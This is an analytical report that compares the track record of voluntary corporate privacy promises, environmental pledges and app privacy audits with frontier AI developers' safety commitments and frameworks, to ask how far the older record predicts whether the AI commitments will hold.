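# Whether the Record of Voluntary Privacy Promises Predicts How AI Safety Commitments Will Hold

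## The question and the two kinds of promise

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law required a company to make, though the law may later hold the company to it. Companies have made such promises about personal data since the late 1990s, and researchers, regulators and auditors have compared many of them with what the companies then did. Since 2023, frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have voluntarily promised to test new models for dangerous abilities, to restrict models that have them and, in extreme cases, to stop building. These AI promises have only a short record, so this report examines how far the longer privacy record predicts whether they will hold.

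In 1999 the internet provider America Online (AOL) promised visitors to its website that it did not "use or disclose information about your individual visits to AOL.COM" to outside companies. Solove and Hartzog's *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014) quotes this privacy promise as typical of its time. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below thresholds set in advance. The wording comes from *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as copied in AGORA, an online archive of AI governance documents.

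AOL only had to refrain from passing records of individual visits to anyone outside the company. This applied every day and to every business partner, and a single transfer would have broken the promise. An investigator with access to AOL's servers and contracts could establish whether a transfer had taken place, though a visitor to the site could not. A company that signed at Seoul has much more to do. It must define a threshold, test its model against it, judge whether safeguards reduce the risk enough and, if they do not, give up a product in which it has invested heavily. The company makes most of these judgements itself. The promise to stop applies only in a situation that may not arise for years, and until then outsiders cannot tell whether the company would keep it.

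### Privacy promises and the law of deception

Few American laws covered data collection on the early commercial web. Industry favoured a form of self-regulation called "notice and choice", in which a company posted a privacy policy describing what it collected and shared, and gave users some way to opt out. Solove and Hartzog describe the policies as partly a way to promote companies' practices and partly an attempt to stave off regulation. They cite an estimate that 2% of websites had any privacy notice in 1998; by 2001 virtually all of the most popular commercial sites had one.

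Other forms of promise developed alongside the privacy policy. Private certifiers such as TRUSTe sold seals that a website could display to show that it met a privacy standard. The standard could be modest. The TRUSTe seal on AOL's policy certified that AOL would tell users what information it gathered, how it used it and with whom it shared it. A site that sold its visitors' data could qualify on those terms if it disclosed the sale. Trade groups wrote industry codes. In 1997 the Individual Reference Services Group, an association of companies that sold look-up services on people, adopted principles limiting who could buy non-public data. Transfer registries came next. Under the Safe Harbor agreement of 2000, an American company that wanted to receive personal data from the European Union certified to the US Department of Commerce that it followed a set of privacy principles, and the department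 listed the company publicly. The most recent form is the app-store label, which Apple introduced in 2020 and Google in 2022. An app's developer fills in a questionnaire about data collection, and the store displays the answers beside the app.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ended up enforcing privacy policies, though at first it seemed that users might enforce them as contracts. Airline passengers sued for breach of contract in 2004 and 2005, after several airlines had passed their records to the federal government. The suits failed, mainly because the passengers could not show damages.

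Section 5 of the FTC Act, the source of the FTC's deception authority, prohibits deceptive acts or practices in commerce. The FTC (1983) set out the test for deception in a letter to Congress, and the FTC (2016) restated it in a later policy statement. A representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning that it would probably affect what consumers choose or do. The agency need not show that anyone was in fact misled. It presumes that express claims are material, so a company that wrote "we do not share your data" would have difficulty arguing that the claim did not matter to consumers. If a statement has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the company is responsible for the false one, and fine print may not be enough to correct it. A privacy policy fits this test well because it is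 a representation, and a contrary practice makes it misleading even if no law required the company to publish it. The FTC generally does not act against obvious exaggeration that consumers do not take seriously, or against opinions that the speaker honestly holds. A company therefore runs less risk with a vague promise than with an exact one, and if it makes no promise, the agency has no broken promise to act on.

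### AI safety promises since 2023

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight promises to the White House. According to the fact sheet in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), they promised to share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and have insiders and independent experts test systems before release. They also promised to mark AI-generated content, publish their systems' capabilities and limits, study risks to society, build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change, and let outsiders report vulnerabilities.

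Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) recount in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that eight more companies signed that September and Apple followed in July 2024. They also note that the July 2023 promises covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-4. A company some way behind the leaders could release a new model without having promised to test it. For the September signatories, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own best model. Nobody set up a mechanism to monitor whether the companies kept their promises, so Wang and colleagues had to score them from public documents.

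The Seoul commitments of May 2024 went further. The UK government, which hosted the summit with South Korea, announced sixteen signatories, including companies from China and the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. A safety framework is a developer's own rules for testing models for dangerous abilities and for responding if it finds them. The signatories agreed to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and to explain how they chose those thresholds. Their approaches "may evolve" with the science, provided that they give reasons in public, and they may withhold details that are commercially sensitive or would increase risk if published.

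Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the evaluation group METR. Nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must add safeguards or halt. Nine include conditions for halting a release. All twelve provide for their own revision, but only eight include conditions for halting development. California's SB 53 has since required large developers to publish a framework, but companies still largely set their own thresholds.

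### How a framework runs from test to decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) starts from a threat model, an account of how a certain ability could lead to severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It derives two thresholds from the threat model. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it can help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat meaningfully more than the tools available in 2021 could. It reaches "Critical" if, for example, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

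Before deployment, OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model. It tests a version that seldom refuses dangerous requests, to find out what a determined attacker could extract. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask human experts to study it further. The group considers the scores but is not bound by them, because it also exercises "holistic judgment" over all the evidence.

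If the model has crossed a threshold, a second document, the Safeguards Report, describes how the harm could happen, which safeguards are meant to prevent it, how well they work and what risk remains. The group then recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Adequate safeguards must be in place before release at High, and during development as well at Critical, where OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided that it says so publicly, does not meaningfully add to the overall risk and remains more protective than the other developer.

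The Critical provisions became relevant in August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level of hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development. It tightened security and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new controls. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, on OpenAI's latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI attributed the slowdown partly to the evidence about Astra and partly to a separate security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. It confirmed the Critical rating on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026) and released the model with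 stronger protections on September 3, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

So the framework did change OpenAI's behavior, and the company gave something up as a result. Whether OpenAI kept its promise is harder to establish. In the 2025 text, OpenAI left the Critical safeguards unspecified and expected to update the text before any model reached that level. The answer therefore depends on what OpenAI later counted as a Critical standard and when it settled on one.

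### Breach, dilution and lapse

A promise can fail in several ways, and a study that counts only one of them will misjudge the record.

A breach is conduct that contradicts a promise while the promise is in force. Anthropic's public log of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, lists shortfalls that the company found in its own conduct in October 2024 (Anthropic, 2026). It had promised to test its models at least every three months, and it finished one round three days late. Anthropic judged the risk minimal, which seems right, but the delay was still a breach. It was a fairly typical one in that the promise included a number to check it against.

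Dilution weakens a promise so that no breach occurs. A company can rewrite the text, or keep it and read vague words narrowly. For example, a signatory of the July 2023 commitments might have decided that its next model was not "overall more powerful" than GPT-4. Anthropic diluted its promise after its late tests by extending the testing interval from three months to six, on the ground that rushing made the tests worse.

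A far larger change came in February 2026. Earlier versions of the policy had committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes how the third version dropped that commitment and recast several others as recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that one developer's pause does little good if less careful rivals carry on and set the pace. The July 2026 edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* therefore describes many of the company's safety goals as "not hard commitments" but public goals against which it will grade itself. Williams and Freund point out that the old pause had always been conditional, since a footnote let Anthropic relax its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, and they prefer an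 open retreat to a promise that the company would not have kept. They may be right, but the promise was diluted whether or not the reasons were good. Not every revision dilutes the policy. In March 2025, for example, Anthropic added a new threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes.

A promise or programme lapses when people quietly stop applying or maintaining it. The Individual Reference Services Group disbanded in 2001, four years after it adopted its code, and the code's protection ended without any company having to break it. The White House commitments could also lapse, since the companies undertook to follow them only until regulation on the same issues came into force, and nobody is responsible for announcing that this has happened.

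### What it would mean to predict

To estimate how likely a new promise is to fail, a forecaster can start with similar past promises, called the reference class. The share of them that failed is the base rate. If 30 of 100 failed, the forecaster starts at 30% and adjusts for how the new promise differs from them.

It is hard to decide which promises are comparable. The Seoul promise is a voluntary promise by companies, a promise made while being watched by governments that might otherwise regulate, and a promise to forgo revenue if some condition arises. AOL's promise fits the first description and arguably the second, but not the third, and each class may have its own base rate. The observed failure rate also depends on how many failures inspectors catch. If a share *p* of promises fail and inspectors catch a failure with probability *d*, they will observe failures in a share *p* × *d*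 of cases. An observed rate of 10% means a true rate of 20% if inspectors catch half of all failures, and 50% if they catch a fifth. A list of enforcement cases is even less informative because it doesn't count the promises that companies kept.

"Predict" could mean at least three things. One is that the overall failure rate carries over, so if three privacy promises in ten failed, about three AI safety promises in ten will. Even with the correct rate, we could predict little about so few companies. With twelve independent promises and a 30% chance of failure for each, anything from one failure to six would be unsurprising. And the promises are not independent, because many developers modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and all face the same competition.

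Prediction could instead mean that the same types of promise fail in privacy and AI safety. Perhaps companies publish the documents they promised but keep the revenue they promised to give up, or break exact promises and dilute vague ones. This pattern could hold even if the two fields' overall failure rates were far apart, and it would be more useful than those rates to anyone drafting the next commitment.

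Or it could mean that the record shows which companies will fail, either because certain traits go with broken promises or because a company that broke its word on privacy will do so again on safety. The two records cover only some of the same companies. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have long histories with personal data as well as AI safety frameworks. OpenAI and Anthropic were founded in 2015 and 2021, too late to have made promises in the early years of web privacy, so a forecast for them has to rest on traits they share with other companies.

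## Why companies keep or break voluntary promises

To know which traits to look for, a forecaster needs some account of why companies keep voluntary promises. The simplest account comes from the economics of law-breaking and treats the decision as a calculation. A company gains by breaking a promise when

*G* > *q* × *F* + *R*

where *G* is the gain from the breach, *q* is the chance that someone detects and punishes it, *F* is the penalty, and *R* is the expected loss of reputation.

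A penalty five times larger than the gain from breaking a promise can still fail to deter a company that will probably never pay it. Suppose a hypothetical company could earn $100 million by selling data it promised to keep private, and its customers would not care. If it faces a 5% chance of a $500 million penalty, the expected cost is $25 million, so it comes out $75 million ahead on average by breaking its promise. Doing so remains profitable unless the chance of the penalty rises to 20% or the penalty rises to $2 billion.

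*q* is the chance that outsiders detect a breach multiplied by the chance that a regulator punishes a detected breach. If outsiders detect a quarter of all breaches and a regulator punishes a fifth of those, *q* is 5%. Damage to reputation also depends on detection, since customers cannot leave a company over a breach they never hear about. The model omits a good deal, including managers who keep promises because they think they should and breaches that result from carelessness. Anthropic's late tests, for example, presumably did not result from a calculation of these chances.

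### Cheap talk and the free lunch

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and is not bound by it. Listeners whose interests differ from the sender's have little reason to believe it, because an insincere sender could say the same thing. If the public regarded corporate promises as cheap talk, companies would earn no credit for making them and suffer no harm for breaking them.

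The evidence on climate promises is less clear-cut. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) followed 1,041 companies that had promised to cut emissions by 2020. Of these, 633 met their targets, 88 missed them and 320 never disclosed the outcome. Media sentiment and environmental ratings had improved after companies announced the targets, but the researchers found that missing them had no significant effect on share prices, media sentiment, ratings or shareholder proposals. They call this an opportunity for a "free lunch", because a company can benefit from making a promise without being penalized for breaking it.

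The media covered only three of the 88 failures, and all three companies had admitted the failure in their own reports. Two of them, FedEx and Kraft Heinz, appeared in headlines, and their shares then fell 4% to 6% relative to what the market would predict. Two cases prove little, but they suggest that a failure can damage a company's reputation when the news gets out, and that companies that admit their failures may bear most of the damage.

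The 320 targets with undisclosed outcomes matter more for estimating a base rate. Some companies had replaced their targets with more ambitious ones. But Jiang and colleagues could calculate some of the missing results from disclosed emissions, and 63% of those targets would have failed. If the rest failed at the same rate, the overall failure rate would rise from 8.5% to about 28%.

Some promises do seem to convey information. *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) examined 2,417 announcements made between 2006 and 2023. Share prices fell by an average of 0.235% over five days, after adjusting for general market movements. They fell further when the company had outside assurance of its emissions data or a long record of publishing them, and the companies with larger falls later cut their emissions intensity more. Investors apparently expected these companies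 to spend money on keeping their word. The average effect is small, but it suggests that investors did not think all such targets were empty.

### When the cost arrives after the benefit

A company often benefits from a promise immediately, through good publicity or a reprieve from regulation, but pays for it years later. Suppose a company gains $30 million in goodwill by promising to withdraw a product if it proves dangerous. Withdrawal would cost $100 million, and the company puts the chance of danger at 10%. The expected cost is therefore $10 million, so the promise is worth making even if the company fully intends to keep it. But if the product does prove dangerous, the company will already have collected the $30 million. Its managers will then compare the $100 million cost of withdrawal only with what they could still lose by breaking the promise.

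Economists call this problem time inconsistency. Because of it, a company's sincerity when it signs is weak evidence of what it will do later, particularly if the managers who signed have left. A company can reduce the problem by arranging in advance for a breach to carry a penalty, for example by tying executives' pay to the promise. Among companies whose share prices fell when they announced emissions targets, Jiang and colleagues found significant cuts in emissions intensity only where executives' pay depended partly on environmental or social goals. Companies that adopt such pay may have been more committed to begin with, so the pay may explain only part of the cuts.

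### Competition

Competition can push a company to break a promise it would prefer to keep. Suppose two companies have both promised to delay a product until they finish testing it. If both wait, neither loses many customers to the other. If one releases early, the other loses sales every week it waits, so it has more to gain from breaking its own promise. A company may break its promise just because it expects its rival to release first. A company that dislikes breaking its word can rewrite the promise instead. Anthropic made a version of this argument about competition when it dropped its commitment to pause.

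A broken promise may harm everyone in the industry. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that the harm from failed self-regulation often falls on the whole industry. Each company is then tempted to free-ride and let the others spend money on protecting the industry's reputation.

### Responsible Care and the problem of who joins

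The American chemical industry tried to solve this problem with a common code. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. During that decade, an accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association launched Responsible Care and required all its members to adopt it. The programme had ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices.

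Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, had few requirements that anyone could check. Its pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, so a company could arguably comply by making a trivial reduction. Members assessed their own progress. One board member described the industry association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had expelled nobody for falling short by the time King and Lenox published *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* in 2000.

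A voluntary scheme that cannot exclude poor performers invites adverse selection. The term comes from insurance, where the people most eager to buy a policy are often those most likely to claim on it. Poor performers have the most to gain from joining such a scheme, because membership makes them look like everyone else. The same worry applies to privacy seals. Moral hazard can follow, because a company may make less effort once membership has relieved the outside pressure on it.

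King and Lenox tested both ideas with data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies. US law required the facilities to report their toxic emissions, whether or not their owners had joined Responsible Care. The researchers weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and line of business.

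Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members of Responsible Care, as adverse selection would predict. After joining, members improved no faster than non-members, and in some models more slowly. This negative effect disappeared when the researchers compared each company or facility with itself over time, so the safer conclusion is that the programme did not help. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully, which would have made them look dirtier. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so the programme would have looked successful to anyone who examined only its members.

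Later work on pollution reached a similar conclusion. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, using statistical methods meant to remove the effect of who chose to join the programme. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable non-member plants.

However, in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, the same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), estimated that Responsible Care prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69%. A second method gave only 0.66, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The inequality may explain why the results for pollution and accidents differ. A company gains much less by neglecting its promise on accidents, because an explosion destroys its own plant and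 attracts public attention, whereas the neighbours bear most of the harm from routine emissions.

The programme made third-party certification mandatory in 2005. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) compared member and non-member facilities between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no statistically significant effect on accidents. Inspection adds little if it misses the behaviour that matters, or if companies that fail face no consequences.

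The nuclear power industry had stronger enforcement behind its scheme. Its association, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, twice gave its assessment of a member to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox cite research crediting the institute with a large reduction in accident risk. They note that the institute had fewer companies to manage and that government regulation had reduced competition among them, so the threat of punishment probably explains only part of its success.

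### Promises under a regulator's eye

A regulator can affect whether companies keep a voluntary promise even if it does not enforce the promise directly. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had committed to police themselves under a US Environmental Protection Agency programme that reduced penalties for companies that found, reported and corrected their own violations. The paper examines which of these facilities later improved their compliance.

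Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. The simple inequality predicts the first result but not the second, since a threat should give companies more reason to keep a promise. Perhaps companies that promise under threat mainly want the threat to go away. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through, which somewhat supports forecasting from a company's own history. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace enforcement based on deterrence.

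Like regulators, customers can pressure companies to keep their promises. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, found that companies in China with the same kind of certificate complied to different degrees, depending partly on whether their customers monitored them and seemed likely to punish noncompliance.

### A voluntary promise that worked

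The Amazon soy moratorium shows how much a voluntary scheme can achieve. In 2006, after a Greenpeace campaign linked soy to rainforest destruction, traders that bought about 90% of the Amazon's soy agreed to stop buying from newly cleared land. The cut-off date for clearing later became July 2008. Each year a working group of traders, environmental organisations and government agencies used satellite data to list farms that had broken the rule, and traders had to check their suppliers against the list.

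Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues (2020), in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation*, separated the moratorium's effect from that of other policies by combining three comparisons of deforestation: before and after 2006, on land suitable and unsuitable for soy, and in the Amazon and the neighbouring Cerrado savanna. They estimated that the moratorium reduced deforestation on soy-suitable Amazon land by 35% over its first decade, saving 18,000 ± 9,000 square kilometres of forest. Within the state of Mato Grosso, the effect was largest where the working group monitored the land and farmers had entered their properties in a public registry. The researchers found no significant reduction where neither was true.

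Keeping the promise also cost the traders fairly little. *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium* (Rausch, Reis and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least 9.7 million hectares of land suitable for soy had been cleared before the cut-off, and the Amazon's soy area more than tripled under the agreement. Membership helped traders satisfy foreign buyers, and few large competitors remained outside the agreement to undercut them.

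Keeping the promise then became more expensive. Mato Grosso and other soy-producing states passed laws withdrawing tax incentives from companies whose environmental standards went beyond legal requirements, and Brazil's competition authority investigated whether the traders had acted as a cartel. The traders had kept the promise for nearly twenty years, but most left within months, in early 2026. In August, Brazil's Supreme Court upheld the state laws while confirming that the pact itself was constitutional, as Sá Pessoa (2026) reported in *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy moratorium*. Rausch and colleagues expect the pact's end to cause about 1.4 million hectares of additional deforestation over the next decade.

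### Five conditions

The original inequality is incomplete because it leaves out a company's option to rewrite or abandon its promise. Suppose the invented data seller now faces a penalty of $3 billion. At a 5% chance of punishment, a breach has an expected cost of $150 million, more than the $100 million it would bring in. But if rewriting the policy would cost $10 million in complaints and lost customers, the company will dilute its promise instead of breaching it, and sell the data anyway. Something similar may have happened with the emissions targets. Jiang and colleagues found that more targets disappeared in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure or carbon pricing, and suggest that companies under greater pressure may lose less by dropping a target than by missing it openly.

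Whether a promise holds depends on five conditions. The first is how much the company gains by breaking it, which can rise long after the company has signed. The second and third are the chance of detection and the size of the penalty. These multiply, so a large fine achieves nothing if nobody can discover the breach. The fourth is how precise the promise is. An inspector can check a cut-off date against a satellite image, but cannot establish that a company has failed at "ongoing reduction". The fifth is what the company loses by revising the promise. If it loses nothing, even certain detection and an enormous penalty protect the promise only until the company changes the wording.

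## Tests of websites and apps against their privacy promises

Outsiders can detect some privacy breaches without the company's help. An app that passes a user's location to an advertiser has to send it over a network, and whoever controls the phone can record the transmission. Researchers have used such recordings, and sometimes the program code, to compare what developers disclosed with what their products did. They report mismatch rates from about 5% to more than 90%, and much of that variation comes from differences in what they counted.

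### How a test works

*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Andow, Mahmud and colleagues, 2020) describes a fairly typical test that uses a tool named PoliCheck. PoliCheck first turns an app's privacy policy into simple statements about who collects what. From "we share device identifiers with advertisers", for example, it extracts the recipient (advertisers), the action (collect) and the data (device identifiers). It treats denials the same way, with "not collect" as the action.

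Next, the researchers run the app on a phone they have modified to log the app's activity. A program usually does the tapping, because thousands of apps are too many to test by hand. For *Won't Somebody Think of the Children?* (2018), a study of children's apps, Reyes and colleagues had a program tap and swipe at random for about ten minutes per app. They searched the outgoing traffic, including most encrypted traffic, for the phone's location, the owner's email address and the numbers that identify the device.

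PoliCheck then identifies who received each item. For example, if an app sends an identifier to a server owned by Unity, a company that supplies game software and analytics, PoliCheck looks for statements in the policy that cover both the identifier and Unity. It classes the disclosure as clear if the policy names the exact data and recipient, and as vague if only broad terms such as "third parties" cover them. The disclosure is omitted if nothing in the policy covers the transmission, incorrect if the policy denies it, and ambiguous if the policy contradicts itself. Clear and vague disclosures both count as consistent.

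Finally, people check a sample of the results. Andow and colleagues drew 180 transmissions, set aside 27 that they could not settle, and agreed with PoliCheck on 139 of the other 153, or 91%. They confirmed 35 of the 38 cases in which PoliCheck found that a policy falsely denied the practice, but only 18 of the 25 in which it found that a policy omitted it. In most of the cases PoliCheck got wrong, the policy did cover the practice, but the software failed to combine information from several sentences. *mopri* (2026), which presents a newer testing tool, describes comparing policies with practice as highly prone to errors because policies have no standard machine-readable form.

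The recordings are also incomplete, because random tapping seldom gets past a login screen and a recording made on the phone cannot show what a company does with the data on its own servers.

### App policies

*Enabling Multilingual Privacy Policy Audits* (2026), one of the latest large tests, ran 2,611 Android apps and retrieved genuine privacy policies for 2,187 of them. Of these, 491 apps (22%) sent a type of personal data that was missing from their policy. The rate was 38% for apps with Spanish policies and 13% for apps with English ones, although the two groups sent personal data about equally often. Developers may have written less complete policies in Spanish, but a classifier that was less accurate in Spanish would produce the same gap.

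Andow and colleagues tested 13,796 Android apps and found an omitted or incorrect disclosure in 42.4%. That is almost twice the 2026 rate, but it excludes 23,488 apps that sent none of the data being tracked, whereas the 2026 rate includes such apps. If we count only the apps that sent personal data, the 2026 rate rises to about 39%. The two studies also differ in how closely they matched data and recipients, so the similarity between these rates may be partly luck.

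Most of the 42.4% consists of omissions. Only 5.2% of the apps (719) sent data that their policies denied collecting or sharing. The policy for the game Furby BOOM!, which had over 10 million downloads, stated that the developer's apps "do not send the device ID or IP address" to the developer or anyone else, but the game sent the phone's permanent identifier to Unity. This broke an explicit promise, whereas a developer that leaves a practice out of its policy may never have promised anything about it.

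Vague wording is far more common than false denials. Only 0.5% of the transmissions had a clear disclosure, and about half of the apps disclosed sharing with outsiders in broad terms. A developer that writes "we may share information with third parties" has covered almost any transfer in advance. PoliCheck counts this as consistent, so developers score better by using vague wording that also lowers their legal risk. Nearly every app would have failed a test that required developers to name the data and the recipient.

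*MAPS* (Zimmeck, Story and colleagues, 2019) covered 1,035,853 free Android apps by analyzing their code instead of recording their traffic. It found an average of 2.89 potential problems per app, counting one whenever the code appeared to access a type of data that no policy disclosed. For example, 15.3% of apps accessed location, and 12.1% had at least one location practice that no policy disclosed. However, an app can read a phone's location to display a map without sending it anywhere. Nearly half of the apps had no link to a privacy policy, so many of the problems reflect missing policies rather than false ones.

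### Children's apps and the certified minority

Reyes and colleagues tested 5,855 Android apps whose developers had assured Google that they complied with the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. This US law generally requires a parent's verifiable consent before a company collects personal data from a child under 13. About 57% of the apps potentially violated it. The researchers say "potentially" because the law has exemptions and they could not see what advertisers did with the data they received.

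The 57% combines practices of very different seriousness. In 4.8% of the apps, the researchers saw location or contact details leave the phone without consent. A program tapping at random cannot give a parent's consent, so this evidence is fairly direct. Forty percent of the apps sent personal data without standard encryption, and 18.8% sent identifiers to advertising or analytics services whose terms prohibited using the services in children's apps.

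Some developers had certification from private organisations that the FTC had approved to review children's products. Certified companies face more lenient enforcement. The researchers identified 237 certified apps and found that 24 of them, or 10.1%, sent location or contact details without consent, about double the rate for the whole sample. TRUSTe had certified ten of those 24. Without the apps that TRUSTe certified, the rate falls to 14 in 213, or 6.6%.

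The certified apps therefore did no better overall, and the evidence that they did worse depends heavily on one certifier. The sample is also uncertain, because most certifiers did not publish lists and the researchers had to search the web for seals. Still, the result resembles the one for Responsible Care, whose members polluted more than their peers when they joined.

### App-store labels

Results vary even more for labels than for policies, although labels should be easier to test because every developer answers the same questions. Koch and colleagues recorded the traffic of 1,687 iPhone apps and found that 16% sent data their developers had not declared, according to *Data Safety vs. App Privacy* (2023). For Google's labels, *PrivPRISM* (2026) cites a study of nearly 5,000 Android apps by Arkalakis and colleagues, in which 81% misrepresented their data practices. The two rates are not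 directly comparable, because the stores use different forms and the teams used different tests.

Even on Apple's store, the share of apps found to contradict their privacy labels depends on what researchers look for. *Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023) cites a study that searched 1,759 iPhone apps for tracking libraries, which are packages of ready-made code from advertising and analytics companies. Of the apps whose labels declared no data collection, 80% contained at least one. A library's presence is a reason for suspicion, but the app may never use it to send data. Xiao and colleagues addressed this weakness in *Lalaine* (2022) by comparing the labels of 5,102 iPhone apps with their data flows, and they also investigated why developers' labels were wrong.

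Other researchers compare an app's label with its privacy policy without running the app. *Data Safety vs. App Privacy* cites one such study, which found possible discrepancies in 88% of the iPhone apps that had both documents. This rate is hard to interpret because a discrepancy does not always mean that the label is wrong. Google's labels also often disagree with the corresponding policies, but *The Overview of Privacy Labels and their Compatibility with Privacy Policies* (2023) points out that a company may write one policy for several apps and websites. Such a policy will mention data that a particular app does not collect and that its label can correctly omit.

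More troublingly, *Do Android App Developers Accurately Report Collection of Privacy-Related Data?* (2024) examined 70 Google labels by hand and found that 37% denied any sharing with third parties even though the app's own policy indicated that it took place. *Disclosure Divergence* (2026) notes that developers write both the label and the policy themselves, and that nobody systematically checks either one against the app's behaviour.

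### Cookie refusals

European law requires websites to obtain consent before they set non-essential cookies, which are files stored in the browser that companies often use to track visitors. A site that displays a "reject" button implies that it will honor a refusal. *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance* (Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues, 2024) examined 97,000 websites popular in the European Union. Of those that offered a way to refuse, 65.4% probably collected the visitor's data even after the visitor refused.

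Like all tools of this kind, their software makes mistakes. Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026) extended it to study archived websites in *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*. They report that it was right 91.5% of the time when it flagged a missing reject button, but caught only 65.2% of the banners without one. Those figures measure how well it analyzes banners, not how well it determines whether a cookie that remains after a refusal is used to track the visitor, which is probably harder.

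A newer measurement shows how much depends on that decision. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* (2026) reports an average of 12.8 cookies per site after a refusal on 602 sites, compared with 12.7 before the visitor made any choice. Marketing cookies made up 17% of the total before any choice, 13% after a refusal and 34% after acceptance. That works out at about 2.2 marketing cookies per site before the choice and 1.7 after a refusal. Refusing therefore mainly prevented new tracking and removed little of what was already there. This conclusion is uncertain, because the researchers could not classify about half of the cookies.

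### Machine-readable policies

An older web standard, the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), was meant to make privacy policies easy for software to read. It came out of an industry self-regulation effort and appeared in 2002. A website could summarise its use of cookies in a string of short codes, which Microsoft's Internet Explorer used to decide which cookies to block.

Leon, Cranor and colleagues (2010), in *Token Attempt*, collected these summaries from 33,139 websites and found errors in 34% of them. Their software looked for nonexistent codes, missing required codes, and contradictions, such as a site that claimed both to collect no identifying data and to use it for telemarketing. The researchers did not record any data flows. Websites with TRUSTe seals did no better, with errors in 134 of their 391 summaries. When the researchers counted each domain once instead of each website,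 the overall rate fell to 24%, because a few companies had repeated the same mistake across many sites.

Errors of this kind are easy to detect, but a summary without them can still be false. For instance, 4,360 sites used a summary that had no errors the software could detect, but that a technical blog had recommended because it got cookies past any privacy setting. Leon and colleagues checked 30 of these sites by hand. They could find no readable privacy policy at 15 of them, and none of the policies at the other 15 properly matched the summary.

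### False alarms

Suppose researchers test 1,000 apps, of which 200 are breaking their privacy promises. Their test catches 90% of those apps and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It will flag 180 apps that are in breach and 40 that are not, so about 82% of the flagged apps are in breach. If breaches were much rarer, the same test could produce mostly false alarms.

If only 2% of the apps are in breach, the same test catches 18 of the 20 but also flags 49 of the 980 that are not. Only 18 of the 67 flagged apps, or 27%, are in breach. A researcher who reported the share of flagged apps as the breach rate would put it at 6.7%, more than three times the true figure.

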